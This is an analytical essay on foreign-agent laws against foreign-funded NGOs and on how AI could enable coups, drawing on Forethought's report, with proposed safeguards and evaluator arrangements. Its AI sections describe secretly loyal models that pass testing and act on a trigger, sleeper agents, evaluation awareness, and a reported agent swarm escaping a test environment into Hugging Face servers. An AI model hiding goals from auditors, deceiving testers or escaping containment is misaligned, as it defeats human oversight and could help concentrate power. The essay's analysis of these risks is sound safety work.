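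The argument has some basis. Western governments funded Serbia's opposition after deciding that Slobodan Milošević had to leave office. In 2001 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, called American NGOs "a force multiplier for us". Democracies also worry about foreign influence. Australia passed laws against it in 2018, after reports of millions of dollars in Chinese political donations.

Russia and Georgia compare their laws to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. Since 1966, FARA has required proof that someone acts at the order or request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign principal, so receiving a foreign grant is not enough. Russia's original law, by contrast, treated any foreign funding as foreign control. FARA requires disclosure but doesn't prohibit foreign lobbying, and it led to only seven criminal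 prosecutions between 1966 and 2015.

Georgia's 2025 act is closer to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) because it also requires direction, request or control by a foreign principal. But its definition of political activity could cover almost any attempt to influence society, according to JAMnews' *Expert assesses Georgian Dream's 2024–26 laws targeting civil society*. FARA also has no equivalent to Georgia's most restrictive rules, which require donors to get the government's permission for grants.

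American practice is also open to criticism. Prosecutors filed 21 criminal cases under FARA from 2017 to 2024, three times as many as in the previous half-century. Russia extended its own foreign-agent law to the media after the United States made the Russian state broadcaster RT register under FARA in 2017.

International law gives governments less room to restrict foreign-funded groups than they claim when they invoke sovereignty. Rutzen explains that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows limits on freedom of association only for listed purposes, such as national security and public order, and that sovereignty isn't one of them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia's law in 2022 and 2024, and the EU's top court ruled against a Hungarian law in 2020. Neither court has jurisdiction over Ethiopia, India or El Salvador.

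It also matters whether a transparency law applies to everyone. Israel's 2016 law covered NGOs that got most of their money from foreign governments, but exempted funding from private foreign donors, who supported many right-wing groups. Of the 27 organizations it immediately affected, 25 were human rights groups critical of Israeli policy towards the Palestinians.

### How donors respond

Right and colleagues asked whether donors resist these laws or retreat. They combined a new list of restrictive NGO laws with records of more than 2 million aid projects from 19 donor countries to 110 recipients between 2005 and 2019. They classed a donor as democracy-oriented if the share of its aid going to democracy was in the top quarter.

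Their main analysis uses fixed effects to compare aid before and after each law. Averaged over all donors, democracy aid didn't clearly change. But democracy-oriented donors cut it by about 70%, which the researchers calculate as $3.3 million a year out of an average of $4.7 million.

A second method compares these donors' aid to countries that passed such a law with a weighted average of aid to countries that didn't. By this estimate, aid fell by 57% in the first year and 84% by the fifth. The main result also held when the researchers controlled for other signs of democratic decline, such as less fair elections and the jailing of journalists, so donors don't seem to have been reacting only to a general turn towards autocracy.

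The size of the cut is less certain than its direction. The model uses the logarithm of aid plus one so that it can include years with no aid, and on this scale a fall to zero is very large. If ten donors each give $1 million a year and one stops, total aid falls by 10%. But with aid measured in dollars, the average logarithm falls by 13.8 ÷ 10 = 1.38, which converts to a drop of about 75%. With aid measured in millions of dollars, the same calculation gives 7%.

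When Right and colleagues repeated the analysis without the zeros, the fall remained significant under only one of their two definitions of a democracy-oriented donor. This check probably understates the fall, because it leaves out donors who quit entirely. Of 271 pairs of a democracy-oriented donor and a recipient, 31 had no democracy aid for five years after the law.

After governments passed laws against foreign-funded civil society, donors mostly cut money for NGOs and kept funding government institutions. Aid for services and infrastructure fell by 23% in one version of the analysis and didn't clearly change in the others. A ruler who passes such a law can therefore expect to keep most of the aid for clinics and roads while losing money that was going to critics.

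Earlier research suggests that governments lose more from these laws. Dupuy and Prakash (2018), in *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?*, linked laws restricting NGOs' finances to a 32% fall in aid from individual donor countries between 1993 and 2012. Chaudhry and Heiss (2025), in *Are Donors Really Responding?*, found that donors moved money from sensitive causes to ones the government could accept, whereas Right and colleagues found no such shift. All three studies found that donors pull back, but they differ on how much the government loses as a result.

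Donors don't always cut democracy aid when a government restricts foreign-funded civil society. Ethiopia let donors negotiate exemptions for their own programmes, and only two of its five democracy-oriented donors reduced their democracy aid. The other three kept working through international NGOs, while local groups lost donor support. Cambodia passed a less restrictive law than Ethiopia's in 2015, and all five of its democracy-oriented donors then cut democracy aid by at least half.

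### Threat to rulers or danger to recipients

A crackdown on foreign-funded groups doesn't show that democracy assistance works, because a ruler may restrict these groups either out of fear or because doing so is useful. Supporters of democracy assistance can argue that a ruler has little reason to outlaw harmless groups, and Georgia's refusal to allow a foreign-funded election-monitoring project is consistent with this. But Chaudhry notes that a government can gain politically by calling an NGO a foreign agent even if the NGO poses little threat. India's restrictions also affected hospitals and schools, which are unlikely to bring down a government.

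Critics conclude that foreign money endangers the people it is meant to help. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash urged donors to reconsider how they support liberal causes abroad, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012). A group that depends on foreign grants is easy to discredit and can collapse when a law cuts off the money, as most of Ethiopia's human rights groups did. But many such groups couldn't have raised enough at home, partly because local donors fear retribution.

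The same foreign grant may make an election monitor a threat to a ruler, by letting it cover the whole country, and also make it easy to shut down. Donors can reduce the risk of a shutdown without withdrawing. In OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*, Dupuy and colleagues recommend building reserve funds and seeking legal protection before a contested election, because crackdowns are most likely afterwards. They also found a 12–15% lower risk of restrictions in countries with about three times the average number of international NGOs, though this may be because governments that dislike NGOs let fewer of them in.

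Donors and local groups may also disagree about how much risk to take. In Cambodia, Sweden continued to fund 12 human rights organizations through Diakonia, a Swedish NGO. Diakonia kept a low profile after the 2015 law to protect its staff and avoid losing its registration, and encouraged its partners to do the same. Some partners wanted to be more defiant and called Diakonia "fearful".

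## How AI could change a seizure of power

Soldiers, police officers and officials have stopped some seizures of power by refusing to take part. A leader who could replace them with AI would no longer need their cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research organization Forethought. The report is about AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and some of its scenarios also require robots that can fully replace soldiers.

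### Why coups have needed people

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when the armed forces come to expect that it will. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so most try to be on the winning side. In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes how plotters create that expectation. They seize the radio station and announce that the top commanders support them, and if nobody objects, the claim starts to look true. Some gather the senior officers in a room, tell them that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see if anyone speaks up. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the others prefer the old government, because they don't know how many of their comrades would resist.

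Open refusal can break that expectation. In Burkina Faso in 2015, the plotters gave up after crowds protested and the regular army threatened to retake the capital. Civilian officials can refuse too, as a few of Ukraine's election commissioners did in 2004. Refusal can also come after a coup has succeeded. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because discontent was so widespread.

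An elected president who wants to remove the limits on presidential power needs fewer soldiers but many more clerks, lawyers and police officers. These officials may leak a plan, delay it or resign, so the president has to offer a justification that enough of them will accept.

### Three ways to need fewer people

The most open method is to build an AI workforce that obeys one leader. Heads of state are best placed to do this, since many formally command their armed forces. Senior officers could also try it with the systems under their command. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping those instructions legal. If AI replaced the operators and still simply followed instructions, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. A president could argue that the commander-in-chief should control military robots in the same way as earlier weapons.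 During a crisis with a rival power, anyone who objected could be accused of delaying the country's defence.

The head of an AI company has no authority over an army, so would have to hide the AI systems' loyalty. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next, and the military eventually buys weapons that these systems designed. The weapons behave normally during testing and act on their loyalty only when the chief executive gives the order. Government officials or foreign spies could also plant a secret loyalty, but company leaders have the best access. Davidson thinks control of 10% of a military's AI systems might be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

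Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Plotting on someone's behalf for months is much harder. *AI Integrity* (June 2026) judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence to do this but might gain them soon.

A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. Company executives get first access by default, whereas a head of state would have to take over a project or demand its systems on security grounds. The group could then hack the military's autonomous weapons, or design new ones in an automated factory with no workers to report it. Forethought also imagines officers hacking an AI adviser that the whole military relies on and making it tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded, much as the plotters Singh describes use a captured radio station.

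The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* describes Claude Mythos, a 2026 model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, as an early sign of this. The post argues that such a model lets a group cause targeted disruption with fewer people. Restricting the model keeps it away from criminals but also limits access to fewer people.

An early lead could also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps speeding up, a small head start becomes proportionally larger. If one country is a year ahead of another on the same path, its economy is 10% larger when growth is 10% a year, and twice as large when growth reaches 100% a year.

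### Gradual entrenchment

A leader already in office might use AI, rather than a coup, to become very hard to remove. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a government could check every tax return and permit its opponents had ever filed, and prosecute every mistake. Each case might be legally sound, even if the ruling party's supporters escaped the same scrutiny. AI also makes it cheaper to watch the public. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), democratic governments too have significantly increased their investment in AI surveillance.

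Automation could also weaken a government's reasons to share power. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers gave ordinary people the vote. Rulers needed mass armies and taxes to pay for wars, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Industrial economies later needed educated workers, who gained bargaining power. If machines did the fighting and the work, citizens would have less to bargain with.

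This history doesn't show that democracy would end once those needs disappeared. Many democracies have replaced conscription with small professional armies and kept universal suffrage. But those democracies still needed taxpayers and workers, and advanced AI could reduce the need for soldiers, taxpayers and workers at the same time. Forethought compares the result to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or mineral revenue become less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

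AI could also entrench a leader who had taken power by force. Strikes would matter less if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the leader could even use AI to replace the allies who had helped with the coup.

### The coup model with AI

In Goemans and Marinov's two-stage model, a is the chance that a coup succeeds, b is the chance of holding power without elections, m is the value of elections, and s is the value of the status quo. A plotter attempts a coup if a × (the larger of b and m) is greater than s. The table compares a plotter without AI to plotters for whom AI raises a, b or both, assuming that m is 0.5, s is 0.3, and foreign pressure would cut b by 0.3.

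| Plotter | a | b before and after pressure | Value of attempting under pressure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.25 | No coup |
| AI makes success likelier | 0.9 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.45 | Coup, then elections |
| AI makes power easier to hold | 0.5 | 0.95 → 0.65 | 0.325 | Coup, and the leader stays |
| AI does both | 0.9 | 0.95 → 0.65 | 0.585 | Coup, and the leader stays |

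The pressure that deters the plotter without AI doesn't deter the plotter in the last row or lead to elections. Outsiders would have to cut b by at least 0.45 to get elections. Even cutting b to zero wouldn't prevent the attempt, because a 90% chance of reaching elections worth 0.5 still has an expected value of 0.45. Without any foreign pressure, preventing the attempt would require safeguards that work before or during the coup and reduce a to below about 0.32.

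These numbers show what would follow if AI greatly raised both a and b. They are not a forecast, and nobody has measured either effect. The result also depends on what the plotter has to lose. If a president or company head valued the status quo at 0.6, the same pressure would deter even the plotter in the last row, since 0.585 is less than 0.6. But a ruler who needs fewer people might care less about lost aid and trade, so foreign pressure would cut b by less than 0.3.

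### Reasons for doubt

Courts, journalists and opposition parties would have AI too, and could use it to uncover a plot or plan their response. But Davidson argues that they wouldn't have the same access or authority as the plotters. An opposition party can't install its own software on the army's robots, and excellent legal advice doesn't give a legislator command over them. AI would help defenders most where people still ran the institutions and could act on what they learned.

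Competition between AI companies might be a stronger check. Companies could examine each other's models for hidden loyalties, and a military could let one company's system control a robot while another's could shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both. Davidson thinks that two companies would provide much of this protection. But competition wouldn't stop a president who openly told every supplier to build obedient systems, and suppliers might agree to win the contract.

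Physical control may also keep depending on people for a long time. A modern military has hundreds of kinds of equipment with their own specialized software, and Davidson doubts that one general-purpose model would control them all directly. It might be impossible to corrupt all of that software without a reviewer noticing. A small force can take a capital if others stand aside, but running a country also takes people who repair power lines and unload ships. AI might therefore raise *a* long before *b*, as in the second row of the table, where the leader takes power but then has to call elections.

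Filan raises another obstacle for company leaders. A model that can deceive auditors for its owner might also be deceiving its owner, and even a 5% chance of that could deter someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replies that companies may deploy their models widely despite such doubts, so a plot might add little to a risk they had already accepted.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power alone doesn't prove permanent disempowerment, and that a full argument has to explain why the available ways to correct it would fail. Forethought explains how one of these, refusal by soldiers and officials, could fail, but only if AI can do their jobs. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, without a time frame, and called the figure "very made up".

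### How governments and militaries use AI now

The United States has already used AI in combat operations. In March 2026, the US military used Anthropic's model Claude to help identify targets in Iran, according to news reports cited in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026). In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool meant to speed up commanders' choices. Documents obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.

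AI is entering administrative work as well. The Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). The Pentagon is also starting to use AI to manage classified information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Outside overseers can check only what they are allowed to see, so it matters who sets the rules for such a system.

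The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the Pentagon wants. A single headquarters would concentrate command, but it wouldn't by itself make the weapons obey one person. None of these reports describes a force that could seize a country without human personnel.

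### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wants safeguards in place before AI can give meaningful help to a coup. Its main proposals are:

| Safeguard | Who would act | What it should prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | AI companies | Misuse by any leader |
| Divide command of military AI among several people, or require joint approval for orders | Governments | An army that obeys one person |
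| Let independent auditors inspect models, training data and code | AI companies | Hidden loyalties |
| Split development between teams and protect models from tampering, even by executives | AI companies | Hidden loyalties |
| Buy military AI from several independent projects | Governments | One corrupted supplier controlling the force |
| Use AI to secure critical systems before releasing hacking capabilities widely | Both | Hacking of military AI |
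| Share capabilities with the public or, if they are dangerous, with several trusted bodies | AI companies | Exclusive access |
| Oversee weapons research and avoid merging AI development into one project | Governments | Secret weapons and exclusive access |

Forethought also recommends protection for whistleblowers and off-switches that don't depend on an AI system's judgement.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the rule against helping with coups. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which guides the training of its Claude models, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the document also says that some specialized models don't fully fit it, and Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it. The rule may therefore be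 missing from military models, where a coup plotter would most want it removed.

Anthropic relied on its contract to limit how the government could use Claude. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, calling the label retaliatory and unlawful, as Abiri reports. A supplier that can restrain a president's use of AI may also be able to misuse that control.

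Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. It still expects them to help, because some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, and because other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders might instead use the danger as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies.

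Training AI to obey the law also leaves open who decides what the law means. If military AI always deferred to a supreme court, the judges could seize power themselves, but if it interpreted the law itself, a plotter might find a loophole. Filan adds that some illegal acts turn out well, and that a perfectly law-abiding AI army might have prevented one of them, the American colonies' break from Britain. Forethought doesn't settle on one answer, but recommends testing systems on a very wide range of disputed cases before any military deploys them.

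## What the record implies for preventing AI-enabled seizures of power

The record of democracy assistance and anti-coup policy offers only analogies for preventing AI-enabled seizures of power. Each tool worked under particular conditions, such as a court that would act on monitors' evidence or a junta that needed foreign money. A similar tool is promising against an AI-enabled seizure only if those conditions would still hold.

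### Who has argued from the past

People who study AI-enabled coups have drawn mostly on evidence about how coups happen, and much less on what outsiders have done to prevent them. Tom Davidson notes in his interview with Filan that mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but have done worse against elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power. He expects AI to make this second kind of takeover considerably more plausible.

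*Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to using the policy record. It draws on research into "coup-proofing", the methods rulers use to protect themselves from their own armies, and proposes using them to protect institutions instead. Autocrats often set rival armed forces to watch one another. According to the post, democracies rely more on legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. All of these depend on a plotter needing many people to cooperate. The post therefore suggests building similar safeguards into AI systems, for example by requiring several people to authorize important actions.

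Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good, have discussed democracy but have not applied their arguments to AI takeovers. *Democracy Promotion as an EA Cause Area* cited a review that found conditional aid and election monitoring effective. In a comment titled *Questions about the neglectedness and tractability of this area*, a reader asked in what sense the field was neglected when the US government already spent so much on it. *How To Safeguard Democracy* (2026) recommends acting before a decline begins, but gives no figures comparing interventions.

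Comparisons below without a named source are the author's own inferences, and nobody has tested them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Election observers and auditors did the most good when they could see where people were cheating and when somebody acted on what they found. Their nearest AI counterparts are outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and hidden behaviour.

Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Apollo, itself an evaluator, cites the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers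 of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Apollo says that testing the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Late testing could also let a company head keep a disloyal model away from the evaluators, much as Ghanaian parties moved fraud to polling stations without observers. To prevent this, evaluators would need to see unreleased models, training runs and the AI systems that do the company's own research. They might have no right to see models in classified military systems.

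In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes putting evaluators inside AI companies. This is one of his five principles for American legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models.

Anthropic has already started doing this voluntarily. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety information because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has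 six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

Critics doubt that this amounts to real oversight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the industry, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to let it keep. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic wants to slow a race it is currently winning.

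OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and said these fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

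A company that chooses its own evaluators could eventually choose lenient ones, as some governments do with election observers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

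Somebody must also be able to act on the findings. The letters to Afghan polling managers probably worked partly because a complaints commission could cancel votes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require a government evaluation before each release. The evaluating agency would have no power to block the release, and the company could go ahead if the agency missed a deadline. According to the review, the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up.

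Evaluators who depend on a company's permission could still catch a rogue employee or an honest mistake. They offer much less protection against the chief executive, who can end their access.

### Chips, contracts and market access

Political conditions worked best when the target needed the benefit, believed the threat to withhold it, and could not get it elsewhere. Access to advanced chips could meet all three requirements in many countries. *Extreme power concentration* notes that running AI at scale still depends on a few hardware companies and cloud providers. If a small country's president were building an AI police force that obeyed only the president, foreign governments could threaten to cut off the country's chip supply.

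This would work much less well against a great power. Forethought names the United States as the current leader in AI and China as a possible future one. Neither depends on outside donors the way some juntas do. A leader who expected AI to make their rule permanent would also lose far more by complying than foreigners could take away for refusing.

Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls on China while the two countries cooperate on AI safety. He mainly wants to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Export controls might achieve that, but controls that stay in place regardless of how a government behaves give it no new reason to respect limits on its power.

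*Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more countries can run AI. This might also give those countries leverage, because they could withhold access to the data centres. Their leverage would be limited if the chips and models still came from American companies.

Companies can set conditions for governments too, as Anthropic did when it refused to allow some military uses of its Claude models. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic calls the designation unlawful retaliation, while the government argues that a supplier's ability to influence its models is a security risk.

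Both concerns matter, since either a president or a supplier could misuse military AI to seize power. The dispute also shows that a contract can be a weak restraint, because a government can punish the supplier or look for another one. Conditions would be harder to escape if every capable supplier insisted on them, or if Congress made them law.

Governments have more leverage over companies, which need customers, chips and permission to operate. But that leverage doesn't protect against a government that is itself trying to seize power.

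### Penalties that come too late

Foreign governments have often had months to bargain with a junta after a coup, but sometimes they were still too slow, as ECOWAS was in Niger in 2023. A group that used AI to take over a country's weapons and communications might succeed before foreign leaders had met.

Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, makes the broader argument in an interview published by Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed and may not keep up with large AI workforces. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

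The speed of a takeover matters less if the new ruler still needs people to run ports and power stations. Sanctions and strikes would then hurt much as they do now. The comparison with past coups fails only if AI both makes a takeover fast and replaces most of the people needed afterwards.

Penalties can also deter people, but only those who expect to face a court they don't control. Fear of prosecution and similar consequences probably explains most of the effect of Brazil's municipal audits. Like a Brazilian mayor, an AI company's chief executive generally doesn't control the courts, at least until a takeover succeeds, whereas a president who controls the prosecutors has less to fear.

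Amodei proposed speed limits partly to give safety work time to catch up, and they could also give legislators more time. Congress has done little so far. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although the White House may oppose new rules.

### Whistleblowers, courts and legislatures

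In Ukraine in 2004, monitors collected evidence of fraud, a few officials refused to certify the count, and the Supreme Court ordered a new vote. The AI equivalent would be employees who notice a hidden loyalty in an AI system, a safe way for them to report it, and courts and legislators who understand the report and can act on it.

Supporting these people doesn't require foreign money. A legislature can pay for its own technical staff, which would avoid the foreign-agent laws that have closed many civic groups. But whistleblowers can help only while companies still employ people who would notice wrongdoing, and in Forethought's scenario the chief executive has already replaced them with AI.

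A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to protect employees who talk to outsiders. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

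The researchers said OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

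OpenAI didn't say exactly what the three had done, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The dispute also wasn't about a seizure of power. But evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and companies have legitimate secrets to protect. If staff can't predict which conversations could get them fired, they will probably say less. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would help, whoever was right in OpenAI's case.

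### The pessimistic inference

A pessimist could say that decades of democracy assistance had small average effects, that rulers adapted to it, that governments enforced anti-coup rules selectively, and that these tools worked worst against determined incumbents. Someone trying to seize power with AI would be at least as determined and better equipped.

The small average effects are the weakest part of this argument. They come largely from modest grants spread across many countries and purposes, and researchers measured them with national democracy scores. A rule that nobody may command an army of robots alone is so different from a grant to train judges that we can infer almost nothing about the size of the rule's effect from the grant's. The failure of voter information campaigns is more relevant, because publishing a company's risk assessment may also achieve little if nobody who reads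 it can penalize the company.

Adaptation is likely to be a problem with AI too, because people who want power will look for ways around any safeguard, and AI could help them find the gaps. Apollo lists "evaluation awareness" among the limits of current testing, meaning that a model, unlike a polling station, may detect that it is being tested.

Enforcement will probably be selective whenever the enforcers benefit from the offence. African presidents punished coups more consistently than their own extensions of power. A government that wants obedient military AI has a similar conflict of interest when it regulates the companies that could supply that AI. AI companies have commercial reasons to expose one another, which African presidents mostly lacked, but those reasons help only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing.

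The poor results against determined incumbents are the most worrying part of the record for preventing AI-enabled seizures of power. But nearly all of that evidence comes from outsiders putting pressure on poorer countries. American judges, legislators, officers and voters are the people best placed to restrain an American president, and studies of foreign aid don't measure how well they would do it.

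### The optimistic inference

One reason for optimism is that little has been tried so far. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on extreme AI-enabled power concentration, and as of September 2025 it knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. The United States alone spent billions of dollars a year on democracy assistance before 2025. Because the problem is so neglected, the first few million dollars spent on it may achieve more than the same amount added to work on a familiar problem.

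But a small budget doesn't show that added effort would shrink the problem much. 80,000 Hours says it would not yet confidently direct lots of people towards any intervention, and that the forces concentrating power may prove too strong. Forethought is more hopeful and believes countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts immediately, but nobody has tested those measures against a real plot.

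The small number of leading AI developers is a better reason for optimism. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five, so evaluators could realistically cover them all, whereas election observers may face hundreds of thousands of polling stations. But missing even one company could be disastrous, unlike missing one polling station, which rarely changes an election. Each company also has many models and training runs where someone could hide misconduct.

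Another advantage is that legislators can still write rules for military AI before anyone has an automated army to defend. New rules would face weaker opposition now, which is the main reason to act early. The past record gives limited support for the idea that early action works better. Democracy aid looked more effective outside periods of democratic decline on one index, but about equally effective during and outside them on another.

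Safeguards built into AI systems have no close parallel in the record. Donors could train officers to respect a constitution, but couldn't copy that training into every soldier. A developer can give every copy of a model the same refusal to help with a coup, but anyone who controls the training can also remove the refusal from every copy at once. Forethought replies that no leader could unilaterally remove some protections, such as government oversight and contract terms that the technology itself enforces. That holds only if no one person controls the technology.

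Forethought and 80,000 Hours also argue that most powerful people would lose if someone else took over, so they have reason to support limits that apply to everyone. The African Union offers a partial test of this argument. Its members agreed on strong rules against coups, because any president could be overthrown, but were much less willing to restrain one another from staying in office. Leaders may therefore be more willing to ban secret loyalties in AI than to limit their own command of it.

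The fact that democracies have survived earlier technologies is less reassuring. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that democratic institutions have so far withstood bots and online propaganda, but argues that AI could cause a more fundamental change in the balance of power between citizens and those who govern them.

### What a small effect would be worth

Suppose that the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power is 2% over some period, and that a set of safeguards cuts it by a tenth, to 1.8%. That reduction of 0.2 percentage points could be very valuable if the seizure would affect hundreds of millions of people and might be permanent. But both the 2% and the one-tenth reduction are assumptions, since the record doesn't provide an estimate of either.

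Side effects could offset some or all of the reduction. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make a company takeover harder but a takeover by government officials easier. If each accounts for half of the 2%, and oversight cuts the first by 30% but raises the second by 10%, the total falls by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 percentage points. If oversight instead raises the second by 30%, the total doesn't change. Publicity could also backfire by prompting ambitious people to attempt a takeover or by starting a scramble for power.

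Nobody could confirm such a small improvement by counting outcomes. With the formula used earlier for coups, reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 observations in each group. Researchers will have to test intermediate steps instead, such as whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty that another team has planted in a model.

### Comparison with technical alignment

In an Alignment Forum post, Forethought calls AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself, and much more neglected. The record of democracy assistance and anti-coup interventions can improve this comparison in one respect, by showing how powerful people respond when others try to restrain them, which experiments on AI models can't show.

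The record on aid and coups can't show whether the next dollar should go toward preventing AI-enabled seizures of power or preventing an AI takeover. If the risk of an AI takeover were 10%, alignment research would need to cut it by only a fiftieth to remove the same 0.2 percentage points. Comparing the two problems requires estimates of each risk, how much extra effort would reduce it, and how bad the outcome would be. Studies of aid and coups provide none of these estimates for AI.

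Readers of Forethought's post disagreed about how the risks of human and AI takeover interact. The post argued that work on coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One reader objected that a human takeover might end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If it removed that risk completely, it would be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. A reply argued that a plotter would have to rely on AI systems to seize power, with few people to control them. If those systems then handed power to the plotter, they were probably well aligned anyway, so the coup would mostly have replaced futures in which nobody took over.

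Some measures reduce both risks. An audit for loyalties that a chief executive planted in an AI system may also reveal a goal that nobody intended. Other measures involve a trade-off. Merging all advanced AI development into one project could reduce the competitive pressure to neglect safety, but it would also give whoever ran the project exclusive access to the most powerful systems.
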